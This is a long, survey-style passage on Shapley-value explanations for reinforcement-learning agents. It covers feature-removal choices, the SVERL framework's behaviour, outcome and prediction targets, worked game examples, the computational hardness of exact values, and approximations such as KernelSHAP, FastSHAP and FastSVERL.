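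According to the documentation for SHAP, its general-purpose explainer replaces a missing feature with values from a background dataset that the user supplies. If that dataset is a single row of zeros, missing features are set to zero. For an agent, the natural background is a sample of states it has visited, so the explanation depends on which policy gathered the sample and how long that policy ran. For models built from decision trees, the user can omit the background data, and SHAP then uses the number of training examples that went down each branch.

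DeepSHAP, a faster version for neural networks, also assumes independent features and treats the network as if it were linear. Kim and colleagues use it in TalkToAgent to estimate how much each state variable contributes to an action's value. In the water-tank system they tested, the levels in connected tanks are unlikely to be independent. Beechey and colleagues note that earlier studies applying SHAP to agents made the same assumption without saying so.

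### When one feature causes another

The two speedometers agree because both respond to the car's speed, and neither affects the other. In other cases, one feature does affect another, as when bending a robot's elbow changes the distance from its gripper to an object. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) introduces a third kind of removal for such cases. It treats the known features as if someone had set them by hand, which changes the unknown features they affect but not the unknown features that affect them.

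Suppose X₁ and X₂ are always equal because X₁ causes X₂. When both are 1, the Shapley values of X₁ and X₂ are:

| Removal | If f = X₁ | If f = X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | ¼ and ¼ | ¼ and ¼ |
| Marginal | ½ and 0 | 0 and ½ |
| Causal | ½ and 0 | ¼ and ¼ |

Causal removal gives X₁ some credit even when f uses only X₂, because X₁ affects X₂. It gives X₂ no credit when f uses only X₁, because changing X₂ doesn't affect X₁.

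Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021), in *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, compared causal and marginal values on a real robot arm that had learned to move a lever to a target angle. The agent observes eight features: three joint angles, the gripper's opening, the horizontal and vertical distances to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. It has four outputs, one for each joint and one that opens or closes the gripper. The researchers explained these outputs rather than Q-values, but both kinds of explanation raise the same question of how to remove a feature.

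They specified that the joint angles cause the distances, and that both affect the lever's angle. They then examined three moments from 15 test runs, when the arm was pushing, grasping and pulling the lever. Causal removal generally gave more credit to the joint angles, and marginal removal gave more to the distances. As the arm pulled the lever, the two distances accounted for more than half of the marginal credit for three of the four outputs.

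Remman and colleagues conclude that causal values can agree better with human intuition, but they didn't ask anyone to judge the explanations. One of their results is evidence against this conclusion. When the arm grasped the lever, causal removal gave the lever's current angle the least credit of any feature overall, although the robot needs to know where the lever is to grasp it. They suspect that the method gave some of the angle's credit to the features that cause it. That would be correct if the question is about ultimate causes, but it would mislead someone who wants to know which readings the controller used.

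Causal removal also requires people to know what causes what and to be able to express those relationships. Remman and colleagues had to place every feature in one causal order because their software required it. They had to include the target angle in that order, although it has no causal link to any other feature, and let the joint angles affect the gripper's opening, which they knew might be wrong.

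### Attributing the difference between two actions

Shapley values can also help to explain why an agent preferred one action to another. If the features are removed in the same way for both actions, the characteristic function for Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) is the characteristic function for a minus the one for b. It follows from the linearity axiom that:

φᵢ( Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) ) = φᵢ( Q(s,a) ) − φᵢ( Q(s,b) )

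A feature that raises every action's Q-value by the same amount, whatever else the observer knows, therefore has the same Shapley value for each action and a Shapley value of zero for the difference between two actions' Q-values. The distance to the finish line in the earlier driving example could be such a feature.

If an agent in Gridworld-A stays where it is when it bumps into a wall, going east wastes one move, so it is worth 7 in the bottom row and 8 in the top row. In state 1, y gets −0.5 for going east and −0.5 for going north, so it gets 0 for the difference between their Q-values. This matches the intuition that y has nothing to do with why the agent prefers north to east.

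Going south, however, is worth 7 in every cell because the agent always ends up in the bottom row with two moves left. North is therefore better than south by 1 in the bottom row and by 2 in the top row. In state 1, y gets 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 for this difference, even though the agent prefers north in both rows. The attribution explains why the preference is weaker than average in state 1, not why the agent has it. The features do not explain a preference that is equally strong everywhere, such as north over east.

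Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, attribute differences between actions under the name counterfactual Shapley values. One of their test cases is a grid where moving right is always best, and they explain each action by the value of the cell it leads to. For the cell with coordinates (0, 0), the Shapley values are:

| | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
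|---|---|---|
| Move right | 3.2 | 7.8 |
| Move up | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| Difference | 0.0 | 2.0 |

Moving right changes only the second coordinate, so that coordinate gets all the credit in the difference. The separate values are harder to interpret. Cell (2, 0) has the same value as cell (0, 0), but its first coordinate gets 5.5 and its second only 3.5. This is probably because Shi and colleagues set v(∅) to 0, which in Gridworld-A also gave credit to a coordinate that made no difference.

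To find v(C), Shi and colleagues train a new network for each subset of features. This avoids impossible states, but each network belongs to a different agent that learned to act with less information. In their results, moving up and moving down from cell (0, 0) have the same value, but comparing right with down gives the two coordinates −1.1 and 3.1 instead of 0.0 and 2.0. They take this as a sign that two actions with equal Q-values can differ in usefulness. The −1.1 more likely comes from differences between the trained networks, since the first coordinate doesn't affect any cell's value.

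The efficiency axiom offers a way to check such tables. If v(∅) is 0, the values for a difference must add up to the preferred action's advantage over the other action, which can't be negative. For one state of a taxi game, Shi and colleagues compare the best action, dropping off the passenger, with the fifth-best and report values of −3.9, −1.9, −0.3 and 0.2. These add up to −5.9, so either they used another baseline there or the figures are wrong.

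They also offer a version that averages the difference over the rejected actions, so a user doesn't have to choose an alternative. For cell (0, 0), it gives −0.4 and 2.4. The average is convenient when an agent has many actions, but it can hide that the agent rejected two actions for unrelated reasons.

### A table of features and rewards

Linearity also connects Shapley values with reward decomposition, because the component Q-values add up to the ordinary one. If the features are removed in the same way for every component, with the same background data, it follows that:

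φᵢ( Q(s,a) ) = Σ_c φᵢ( Q_c(s,a) )

Each feature's credit for the whole Q-value is thus the sum of its credits for the components. In Gridworld-A, one component could be the penalty for moving and the other the reward for reaching the goal. In state 1, y's credit is −0.5 for the first and 0 for the second, because the bottom row is one move further from the goal, but the reward for reaching the goal is 10 from anywhere.

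A richer case is the first of the two imaginary cars, for which driving straight on was worth 9.0 in progress and −4.0 in crashes. Suppose the averages for driving straight on are 9.5 and −1.0, and the car observes only its speed and its distance from the barrier. The Shapley values might be:

| | Progress | Crashes | Whole Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from barrier | −1.1 | −2.1 | −3.2 |
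| Speed | +0.6 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| Total | −0.5 | −3.0 | −3.5 |

The bottom row shows how far each component is from its average, and the right-hand column is what an ordinary Shapley explanation would show. The other columns show that driving fast brings more progress but also more danger. These effects nearly cancel, so speed seems hardly to matter in the right-hand column. The other columns also show that the barrier lowers the Q-value mainly through the risk of a crash, and less by slowing the car down, which neither method could show alone.

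An engineer can make the same table for the difference between two actions. Its bottom row then adds up to the RDX minus the average RDX for those actions, and the entries show which features made each advantage or disadvantage unusually large.

The table depends on the choices made in both methods. Moving a bonus from one reward component to another changes those two components' columns but not the right-hand column. Switching from marginal to conditional removal can change every entry except those in the bottom row, provided the average over visited states stays the same.

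In *BEERL*, Terra, Inam and Fersman (2022) linked the contributions of features to reward components in a system that tilts telecom antennas, Lunar Lander and a pole-balancing task. They produced explanations before and after applying the designer's weights to the components. Because Shapley values are linear, a component's weight multiplies every feature's contribution to that component, so a feature can matter a great deal to a component with a small weight and still hardly affect the agent's choice. According to the abstract, the explanations revealed biases in the reward components, which the researchers then addressed by changing the weights.

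### Shapley Q-values in teams of agents

The term "Shapley Q-value" has an unrelated meaning in research on teams of agents that learn together. There the players are the agents rather than the features of a state, and the payoff is the value the team achieves. If three robots earn one reward for moving a heavy box, each needs to learn whether its own actions helped. Shi and colleagues describe two methods for this kind of problem. SQDDPG uses Shapley Q-values to divide the team's reward according to each agent's marginal contribution, and SHAQ builds the same idea into multi-agent Q-learning. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that agents that contribute more receive more of the reward. These methods assign credit to improve training, and the values don't show which features of a state led an agent to choose its action.

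## Whether the attribution explains a prediction, a choice or a result

A Shapley value measures how much a feature contributes to a number, so its meaning depends on which number researchers divide among the features. They have often divided an agent's state values or Q-values to find out why it acted, but Beechey and colleagues argued in 2023 that this explains something other than the agent's actions.

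Both kinds of value are forecasts of return under the agent's policy. To hide a feature, the characteristic function averages these forecasts over several states, but each forecast still assumes an agent that sees every feature and acts as usual. An agent that couldn't see the feature might act differently and earn a different return, and the calculation leaves this out. The Shapley values therefore show how each feature helps an observer predict the return, but not why the agent acted as it did or how much return it would lose without the feature. This is why the y coordinate in Gridworld-A received −0.5 even though the agent would have gone north without it.

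### Three quantities to explain

Beechey and colleagues call their framework Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning (SVERL). The 2025 version separates three things a user might want explained: the agent's behaviour, the outcome of that behaviour, and predictions of the outcome. The outcome they study is the expected return. Each has its own characteristic function, where C is the set of known features:

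Behaviour: v(C) = E[ π(S,a) | S_C = s_C ]

Outcome: v(C) = the expected return from s if the agent knows only C whenever it is in s, and follows π everywhere else

Prediction: v(C) = E[ V(S) | S_C = s_C ]

Here π(S,a) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state S, and V is an estimate of the state value. A Q-value can replace V. In the outcome function, an agent that knows only C picks each action with the probability that the behaviour function gives. The 2023 paper called this kind of explanation SVERL-P, where P stands for performance. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* keeps the same three targets and aims to compute them with less computation.

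The behaviour function needs justifying because a policy doesn't define what the agent would do with some of its inputs missing. Beechey and colleagues prove that, of all policies that use only the features in C, the averaged one is closest to the original in mean squared error. Shi and colleagues instead train a new agent on each subset of features. A retrained agent might learn to compensate for the missing feature, or even outperform an original agent that was trained badly. Its behaviour is then weak evidence of how the original agent used that feature.

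### Two road signs

Beechey and colleagues illustrate the three functions with a car that follows road signs to its destination. Each sign shows a direction and a distance, which are the car's two state features. The first sign points right and shows 10 miles, so the car turns right. The second points left and shows 2 miles, so the car turns left and arrives. Every action gives a reward of −1, arriving adds 10, and there is no discounting, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second.

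A wrong turn matters more at the second junction than at the first. Turning left at the first leads to the destination by an equally short route, but turning right at the second takes the car off the map, which ends the episode with a return of −1.

The car sees only these two signs, equally often, so an observer who knows either the direction or the distance can tell which sign it is. The characteristic values are:

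| Quantity | Sign | Neither feature known | Either or both known | Credit for each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the turn taken (behaviour) | right, 10 miles | 0.5 | 1 | +0.25 |
| | left, 2 miles | 0.5 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Return (outcome) | right, 10 miles | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| | left, 2 miles | 4 | 9 | +2.5 |
| Predicted return (prediction) | right, 10 miles | 8.5 | 8 | −0.25 |
| | left, 2 miles | 8.5 | 9 | +0.25 |

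A car that knows neither feature turns left half the time, so its return of 4 is the average of 9 and −1. Each feature's credit for the return at the second junction is ½(9 − 4) + ½(9 − 9) = 2.5.

At the first junction, the three answers differ. The sign made the car turn right, so both features get credit for the action. They get no credit for the return, because the car would have earned 8 either way. They lower the predicted return, because they show that the car is at the junction further from its destination. A user who took the −0.25 as a reason against turning right would be mistaken.

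The equal split between direction and distance comes from conditional removal, as it did for the two speedometers. If the car's program uses only the arrow, marginal removal gives direction the full 0.5 for the action at each junction and the full 5 for the return at the second junction. Beechey and colleagues get the same values by assuming a car that follows the arrow when it is visible and otherwise turns at random.

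### Why features disappear in only one state

The outcome function hides features only in the state it explains, so any change in return must come from what the agent does in that state. If the function hid both features at both junctions, the car would turn at random at the second junction, and turning right at the first would be worth 3 instead of 8. The first sign would then seem valuable because of information on the second sign.

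The features stay hidden each time the agent returns to the explained state. Suppose that state is cell 1 of a five-cell grid, where each move gives a reward of -1 and reaching the goal adds 10. The agent should go east from cell 1, for a return of 6, and north from every other cell. With both coordinates hidden, it goes north from cell 1 six times in seven, because that is how often it goes north overall. Going north from cell 1 leaves it in place, so it makes six wasted moves on average before going east, which reduces its return to 0. The return is 4 if only x is hidden and 6 if only y is hidden, so x gets a credit of 4 and y gets 2.

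In cell 2, where north is the right move, y has a credit of about −0.17. Cells 1 and 2 share a y value, so an agent that observes only y goes east a third of the time, compared with a seventh if it observes nothing. Accurate information can therefore lower the return when the agent doesn't observe the rest of the state.

The 2023 paper also has a global version, which hides features in every state and averages the credits over the states the agent visits. On this grid, it gives 1.43 for x and 0.64 for y. Beechey and colleagues suggest using it to find which parts of a self-driving car's observations matter most for driving overall. It is less suited to explaining why the car did something at a particular moment.

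### Three games

In Tic-Tac-Toe, Beechey and colleagues study an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent. The agent can't win, and its reward is −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. In one example, the opponent has two marks in a line and the agent must block the third square. The opponent's two marks get the most credit for the agent's return, as expected, but all nine squares get zero credit for the predicted return. A perfect player draws from every position, so the predicted return is 0 whatever an observer knows about the board.

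Their simplified version of Mastermind shows that a feature can help the agent and still lower its predicted return. The secret code has two letters, each A or B, and every wrong guess gives a reward of −1. The agent guesses AA and learns that exactly one letter is in the right place. This clue gets positive credit for the next guess and for the return the agent achieves, because it narrows the options to AB and BA. It gets a large negative credit for the predicted return, because a clue of zero would have left only one possible code, BB.

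Minesweeper is harder to work out by inspection. Its 4-by-4 board has two hidden mines and about 175,000 possible states. Beechey and colleagues explain two successive moves, in which the agent opens square (4,2) and then (4,4). Square (4,2) gets the most credit for both behaviour and outcome in both states. In the first state, the square is still closed. It gets credit there because the agent is more likely to open a square if it knows the square is closed, and because opening this one is the right move. In the second state, it gets credit because only its number settles where the second mine is, while several squares help to locate the first. For predicted return, open squares generally get positive credit and closed ones negative, because a more open board usually means less uncertainty.

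In the second state, two closed squares that hide mines get negative credit for the return. Beechey and colleagues suspected that seeing these squares closed made the agent more likely to open them, and the behaviour credits supported this. In the first state, seeing one of the mined squares closed also makes the agent more likely to open it, but that square's credit for the return isn't negative. Seeing it closed raises the probability of opening (4,2), the best move, by much more. The credits for the return alone would not have shown either effect.

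### What earlier studies explained

Researchers had applied SHAP to agents for several years before SVERL, often without distinguishing these targets. Rizzo, Vantini and Chawla (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Explainability for Traffic Signal Control*, trained an agent to run the traffic lights at a roundabout, where it chose among 11 signal phases. They applied SHAP to the policy to estimate how road detector readings affected the phase the agent selected, so their attributions explain behaviour. Beechey and colleagues agree, but object that the study doesn't specify which distribution of states it averages over, so its credits are easy to misread.

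In *Towards Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, Schreiber, Ramos and Bazzan (2021) combined SHAP with deep Q-learning and said the result could explain the agent's policy. Beechey and colleagues class it as a prediction explanation because it analyses the value function. They classify a 2020 study of emergency power-grid control by Zhang and co-workers the same way. If a low voltage reading had a large negative credit in such a system, an operator could conclude that the reading lowered the predicted return, but not that it made the agent act.

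Agents with continuous actions are a simpler case. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control* (Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering, 2021) sets out to justify the behaviour of one such agent, which drives a vehicle. SHAP can divide its action among the input features directly, since the average of two accelerations is another acceleration. Remman and colleagues also explain the behaviour of an agent with continuous actions, a lever-pulling robot.

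Averaging makes no sense for actions that are only labels. If an Atari game numbers its moves from 0 to 8, the average of moves 2 and 8 is move 5, which may be unrelated to either. Beechey and colleagues pointed this out in 2023 and proposed dividing the probability of each action instead. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) still define the characteristic function of a deterministic policy as an average of its actions, and their test games include Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine actions. The definition works for their two-action example, where the actions are −1 and 1, because that average depends only on the probability of each. They also give a version based on probabilities, which is valid for any number of actions.

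Qian and colleagues cite SVERL as a way to find how features contribute to value-function outputs. These outputs are one of three things SVERL can explain, and the one its inventors warn against using to explain behaviour.

### When Q-values do explain the choice

The objection applies most clearly to state values, which don't refer to any particular action. But a greedy agent chooses by comparing Q-values, so the gap between two Q-values determines which of the two actions it prefers. In Tic-Tac-Toe, every position has a state value of 0, but in the example the blocking move has a Q-value of 0 and every other move has a Q-value of −1. An attribution of that gap would usually give some credit to the marks that make the block necessary.

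The Q-value of the chosen action alone is not enough, as the example of the nearby finish line showed. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, give a similar example from chess, in which White moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's own queen plays no part in the tactic. Yet removing it from the board lowers the value of every move by roughly the same amount, so a method that looks only at the Q-value of the bishop move marks White's queen as important. Their method, SARFA, first converts the Q-values into shares:

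P(s,a) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ_b exp Q(s,b)

Subtracting the same number from every Q-value leaves these shares unchanged, so the queen gets a low score. SARFA also gives a low score to pieces that mainly affect how the other moves compare, such as a black pawn whose removal would improve a different bishop move. It removes one piece at a time, so its scores are not Shapley values.

Shi and colleagues use Shapley values to attribute the gap between Q-values. They say that SVERL can't explain why an agent prefers one action to another, because it analyses expected returns. This overlooks the explanations of policies in the 2023 paper. For example, at the first road sign, each feature adds 0.25 to the probability of turning right and takes 0.25 from the probability of turning left, so each accounts for 0.5 of the difference. The gap between Q-values also shows whether the choice was close, which SVERL's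 behaviour credits can't show because a greedy agent's probabilities are all 0 or 1.

Attributing the gap can also mislead, as in the road-sign example. At the first junction, turning right and turning left are both worth 8, so there is no gap. At the second, turning right is worth 10 less than turning left. Right is therefore 5 worse than left on average, and at the first junction the direction and the distance each get +2.5, which together close that difference. The two turns are equally good there, but a user could easily take the positive scores to mean that the sign made right the better one. If the car is greedy, it turned right because of how it breaks ties, which no attribution of Q-values can reveal.

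A third question is what a feature was worth to the agent, and here the Q-values are needed again. If the agent has two actions, a and b, and never returns to the state, then:

outcome credit of feature i = [ Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) ] × behaviour credit of feature i for action a

This follows from the linearity of Shapley values, because the return with features hidden is an average of the two Q-values, weighted by the agent's probability of taking each action. The formula gives 0 × 0.25 = 0 at the first junction and 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 at the second, as in the table. With more actions, the credit is the sum of each action's Q-value times the feature's credit for that action's probability. An RDX splits the gap by type of reward, so it can split this credit too. At the second junction, all of the 2.5 comes from the reward for arriving, since both turns carry the same penalty.

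The formula explains how a feature can matter more for the choice than for the result. In one cell of another grid that Beechey and colleagues tested, x contributes more than y to the probability of the best action. Both contribute equally to the return, however, because x also makes the worst action more likely.

The formula requires true Q-values, but a greedy agent acts on its estimates of them. If a network wrongly estimates that an action will return 10 more than the alternative, that estimate explains the agent's choice but not the return it then earns. An engineer investigating a bad decision may need to explain both.

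Explanations based on a value function can match an agent's behaviour, so the 2023 paper goes too far in concluding that they have "no relation" to the agent's performance or behaviour. The 2025 paper gives a counterexample in which an agent rolls two dice and can re-roll either, both or neither. After each action the game ends with probability one half, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if the dice then add up to at least 10. The best policy keeps fives and sixes and re-rolls everything else. When the dice show 3 and 6, their credits for predicted return are −0.22 and +0.23, and the agent re-rolls the 3. Beechey and colleagues found that, in every state, a die has negative credit exactly when the agent re-rolls it. The game suits this kind of explanation unusually well because the agent can choose to replace each feature, and the same match is not guaranteed in other settings.

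### Averaging over many states

For behaviour and predictions, a feature's credits always average to zero over all the states the agent visits, so the average can't show which features matter to the agent in general. Beechey and colleagues prove this for every feature and every policy. It holds because an observer's expectations are right on average, however many features they know. If the agent turns right half the time overall, the expected probability of turning right averages one half, whether the observer knows both features, one or neither. Learning a feature changes the expectation in particular states but not its average, so the feature's marginal contributions average to zero.

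This holds in the road-sign example. Each feature's credits for predicted return are −0.25 and +0.25, and its credits for turning right are +0.25 at the first junction and −0.25 at the second, so both pairs cancel. The credits for actual return are 0 and 2.5, which average 1.25. They don't cancel because their baseline is the return of an agent that lacks information rather than an average over states.

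Switching to marginal removal doesn't help if the background data are the same visited states. Swapping which features are kept and which are replaced leaves the average unchanged, so the terms in the Shapley formula cancel in pairs.

A common alternative is to average the absolute values, as Qian and colleagues do for Ms. Pac-Man. The average shows how large a feature's credit tends to be, but not whether it is positive or negative. One of their three agents took the same action throughout the recorded games, and its attributions were all negligible. Those attributions are correct, since no feature changed what the agent did, but they don't explain why the agent took only that action.

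### A convincing explanation of the wrong numbers

The Taxi example is a reason to read these values carefully. A taxi on a grid has to collect a passenger and drop them off, and trying to do either in the wrong place incurs a penalty of 10. The state features are the taxi's x and y coordinates, the passenger's location and the destination. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues reported that y contributed more than x to the return in a state where the taxi had not yet reached the passenger. They had a good explanation. With access to its x coordinate but not its y coordinate, the taxi might mistakenly try a pick-up before reaching the passenger, and adding y would prevent this.

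In the 2025 paper, they disclosed that they had accidentally swapped the two values. In the corrected results, x contributes more than y. They maintain that their reasoning wasn't entirely wrong, but say it considered only some of the combinations of features that a Shapley value averages over. With four features, x and y can each join eight combinations of the other three, and an explanation that covers only one combination can seem complete.

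The method's inventors could find a persuasive reason for swapped numbers, so other users probably can too. Beechey and colleagues recommend treating such interpretations as hypotheses and testing them, as they did with the closed squares in Minesweeper.

### Features that affect the world but not the decision

Some puzzling behaviour appears only across many actions. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, imagine a music service that plays the same song for 10 per cent of all requests. Each choice may be reasonable, so only the pattern needs explaining. They propose measuring such a pattern with a number and using that number in SVERL-P in place of the return. For tailgating, it could be the average probability that a car doesn't slow down when another is close ahead. Because this average covers only selected states, the credits need not cancel out. They have not yet implemented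 the idea.

Rachum and colleagues also point out that SVERL-P can give zero credit to a feature that strongly affects how the environment works, because it measures how useful the feature is as information for making good decisions. Suppose a headwind makes a drone use the same amount of extra energy on every route, and the wind is unrelated to anything else the drone observes. The drone would choose the same route without knowing about the wind, so the wind gets no credit for either the choice or the return, however much extra energy the drone uses. A prediction explanation would include the wind, because an observer who knew about it would expect a lower return.

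## The cost of Shapley values and how it is reduced

Once an agent has learned its component Q-values, reading them takes almost no computation, but calculating Shapley values takes a lot because each added feature doubles the number of feature subsets.

### Subsets times states

To find the Shapley values of n features, a program needs the characteristic values of all 2ⁿ subsets of those features. With conditional removal, each characteristic value is an average over the states that match the known features, and the program may have to go through all |S| states to calculate it. Explaining one number in one state can therefore require adding up about 2ⁿ × |S| terms.

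The Minesweeper board from the earlier example has 16 features and about 175,000 states. Its 65,536 subsets give about 11 billion terms for one explanation, which Beechey and colleagues regard as the feasible limit of exact calculation. Two versions of Mastermind show how quickly the cost changes:

| Game | Features | States | Subsets | Terms per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastermind, 2-letter code, 2 guesses | 8 | 53 | 256 | 13,568 |
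| Minesweeper | 16 | about 175,000 | 65,536 | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ |
| Mastermind, 4-letter code, 6 guesses | 36 | at least 2.8 × 10¹¹ | 6.9 × 10¹⁰ | at least 1.9 × 10²² |

For a DQN that plays from 28,224 pixels, the number of subsets alone has 8,497 digits.

Marginal removal takes less computation because it averages over a background sample instead of all the states. Lunar Lander has eight features, which form 256 subsets, so with 100 background states, exact Shapley values take 256 × 100 = 25,600 passes through the network. Each pass gives the Q-values of all four actions. An agent this small needs no approximation if marginal removal suits the question being asked.

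Explaining the return an agent actually achieves is harder than explaining an action's probability or a predicted return, where the agent's networks can output the terms directly. For the actual return, each pair of state and subset defines its own policy, which sees only that subset in that state and everything in all other states. The return of each policy then has to be worked out. In Minesweeper, explaining one state requires 65,536 policies, and explaining every state requires about 11 billion. Beechey and colleagues estimated these returns by simulating games, so this part of their Minesweeper explanation was already approximate.

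If the agent can never revisit the explained state, its ordinary Q-values and action probabilities are enough to compute its return with features hidden, as in the earlier formula for outcome credits. This shortcut works in Minesweeper and Mastermind, where no board recurs, but not for a robot that can drive back to where it was.

### What is proved about exact calculation

There is sometimes a method that avoids going through all the subsets, depending on the model, the data and the kind of removal.

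The efficiency axiom shows why exact Shapley values can be hard to compute. Suppose a model outputs 0 or 1, and its n inputs are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The Shapley values add up to the model's output minus its average output, so anyone who has them can work out the average. Multiplying the average by 2ⁿ gives the number of input combinations for which the model outputs 1. Counting these is #P-hard for logical formulas in general, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check. *The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits* (2020) uses this argument to show that exact values are hard to compute for many logical circuits. It also gives a fast method for circuits that are both deterministic and decomposable.

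Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, proved that if the features are independent, computing the Shapley values is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output, up to a polynomial factor. Their method handles all subsets of the same size together. Take features that are 0 or 1 and an explained input in which all are 1. Let v_k be the sum of the characteristic values of all subsets of size k. If each feature's probability of being 1 is raised from p to (p + z)/(1 + z), the model's new average output E_z[f] satisfies:

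Σ_k zᵏ v_k = (1 + z)ⁿ E_z[f]

Calculating the average for n + 1 values of z gives n + 1 equations, enough to find every v_k. Doing this with feature i fixed at 1, and again with it fixed at 0, gives that feature's Shapley value. The difficulty is therefore computing the average output, rather than the exponential number of subsets itself. This average is easy to compute for a decision tree and hard for a neural network.

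*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to marginal removal and to baseline removal, which replaces missing features with fixed reference values. The main results are below. "Polynomial" means that the running time grows only as a power of the problem's size, and an NP-hard problem has no polynomial-time method unless P = NP.

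| Removal | Data | Model | Exact values | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional or marginal (the same here) | Independent features | Linear regression, decision trees, regression tree ensembles | Polynomial | Van den Broeck and colleagues |
| Conditional or marginal (the same here) | Independent features | Logistic regression, sigmoid neural networks | #P-hard | Van den Broeck and colleagues |
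| Conditional | Features linked by one common cause (naive Bayes) | Any class with a model that only reports that cause | NP-hard | Van den Broeck and colleagues |
| Conditional | A recorded dataset | Any class with, for each feature, a model that uses it alone | #P-hard | Van den Broeck and colleagues |
| Marginal | A recorded dataset or a hidden Markov model | Linear regression, decision trees, regression tree ensembles | Polynomial | Marzouk and colleagues |
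| Baseline | None needed | Sigmoid neural networks | Not polynomial unless P = NP | Marzouk and colleagues |

The proof of the last result builds a network that simulates a vote like the one in the parliament example. A party's Shapley value in this network would show whether the party can ever change the outcome, which is known to be hard to decide when there are many parties.

These results imply that exact Shapley values are hard to compute for deep agents. They are hard to compute even for trivial models when features are removed conditionally using recorded states, and for neural networks even with the simplest removal method. But these are worst-case results about exact values as the number of features grows. They don't rule out good approximations, and Marzouk and colleagues leave open how hard those are to find.

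### Sampling orders and fitting a regression

A program can avoid evaluating most subsets by drawing feature orders at random. It estimates each feature's Shapley value as the feature's average marginal contribution over the sampled orders. With 36 features, one order requires 37 characteristic values, so 1,000 orders require at most 37,000 instead of 69 billion. Halving the typical error requires four times as many orders.

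Beechey and colleagues outline a version for agents that also samples the characteristic values. For each feature order, it draws one random state that matches the features up to and including feature i, and another that matches only those before i. The difference in the agent's action probabilities between the two states is one sample of feature i's contribution. Beechey and colleagues did not test how well this works.

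KernelSHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee, estimates all the features' values together by regression. It looks for numbers φᵢ such that adding up those of the known features comes as close as possible to the change in the characteristic value:

minimise Σ_C w(C) [ v(C) − v(∅) − Σ_{i∈C} φᵢ ]²

with Σᵢ φᵢ = v(F) − v(∅)

w(C) = (n − 1) / [ (n choose |C|) · |C| · (n − |C|) ]

The sum covers every subset except the empty and full ones. Those two would have infinite weights, so the method makes the fit match their values exactly, as Sarpong and Commey explain.

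The regression recovers the Shapley values in the earlier example, where a product rises by 10. Changing only the first quantity adds 4, and changing only the second adds 2. These two cases have equal weight, so the regression minimises (4 − φ₁)² + (2 − φ₂)² subject to φ₁ + φ₂ = 10. The solution is φ₁ = 6 and φ₂ = 4.

With 16 features, a subset of one feature has 3,432 times the weight of a subset of eight. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) explains that only a carefully chosen set of weights gives Shapley values, though other weights also give recognisable ways of sharing credit.

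KernelSHAP saves time by fitting the regression to a random sample of subsets. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compared regression with sampling feature orders on two decision trees, one using 10 features and the other using 3 of 100. Regression was much more accurate on both, though sampling orders worked well for small or nearly linear models.

Both methods have to start from scratch for every new state and whenever the agent's policy changes. That is acceptable for an engineer investigating one crash, but not for a display that explains every action as the agent takes it.

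### Explanations in one pass

Some models have a simple formula for their Shapley values. *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) gives the example of a linear model whose missing inputs are set to zero, where each feature's Shapley value is its weight times its input value. Deep networks have no such formula, but a second network can learn to predict their Shapley values.

Training a network to predict Shapley values from correct examples would require computing many Shapley values first. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by using KernelSHAP's regression error as the training loss. Each training step draws an input and a subset C of its features, adds up the network's predictions for the features in C, and compares the sum with v(C) − v(∅). Over many steps, the network learns to solve the regression for all inputs at once, and it can then explain a new input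 in a single pass.

Jethani and colleagues compared FastSHAP's results with those of KernelSHAP run until it converged. On datasets about census respondents (12 features), news articles (60 features) and company bankruptcies (96 features), KernelSHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 model evaluations per explanation to match FastSHAP's accuracy. This comparison leaves out the computation needed to train FastSHAP, so the method saves computation only for someone who wants many explanations.

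### Grouping features

Treating several features as one player also reduces the computation needed. The 36 features of the larger Mastermind game describe six guesses, each with four letters and two clues. With one player per guess, there are only 64 subsets. The explanation then shows which guesses mattered, but not whether the letters or the clues did.

Grouping can also change the credit of features outside the group. In the parliament example, parties A, B and C each had a Shapley value of 1/3. If A and B count as one player with 98 seats, that player gets 1 and C gets 0, because C can no longer change any result. The grouped values are exact for this two-player game, but not for the original game with three players.

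*L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) keeps the features separate and replaces the Shapley value with modified versions for structured data, which take fewer evaluations. It also combines one of them with KernelSHAP's regression to reduce computation further.

### FastSVERL

*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, November 2025) adapts the one-pass approach to agents. Its method, FastSVERL, covers all three types of SVERL explanation: behaviour, outcomes and predictions. It trains one network, the characteristic model, to estimate v(C), and another, the Shapley model, to estimate the Shapley values.

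For behaviour, the characteristic model receives a state in which a placeholder value replaces every feature outside C. It learns to predict the probability that the agent takes action a in the complete state:

L(β) = E[ ( π(s,a) − π̂(s,a | C; β) )² ]

The loss can't reach zero, because states that look the same with features hidden may have different action probabilities. It is lowest when the model predicts the average of those probabilities, which is the characteristic value. In the road-sign example, that average is 0.5 for turning right with both features hidden. Predictions of return work the same way, with the estimated state value as the target.

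The Shapley model uses FastSHAP's loss, with v(C) supplied by the characteristic model:

L(θ) = E[ ( v(C) − v(∅) − Σ_{i∈C} φ̂ᵢ(s,a;θ) )² ]

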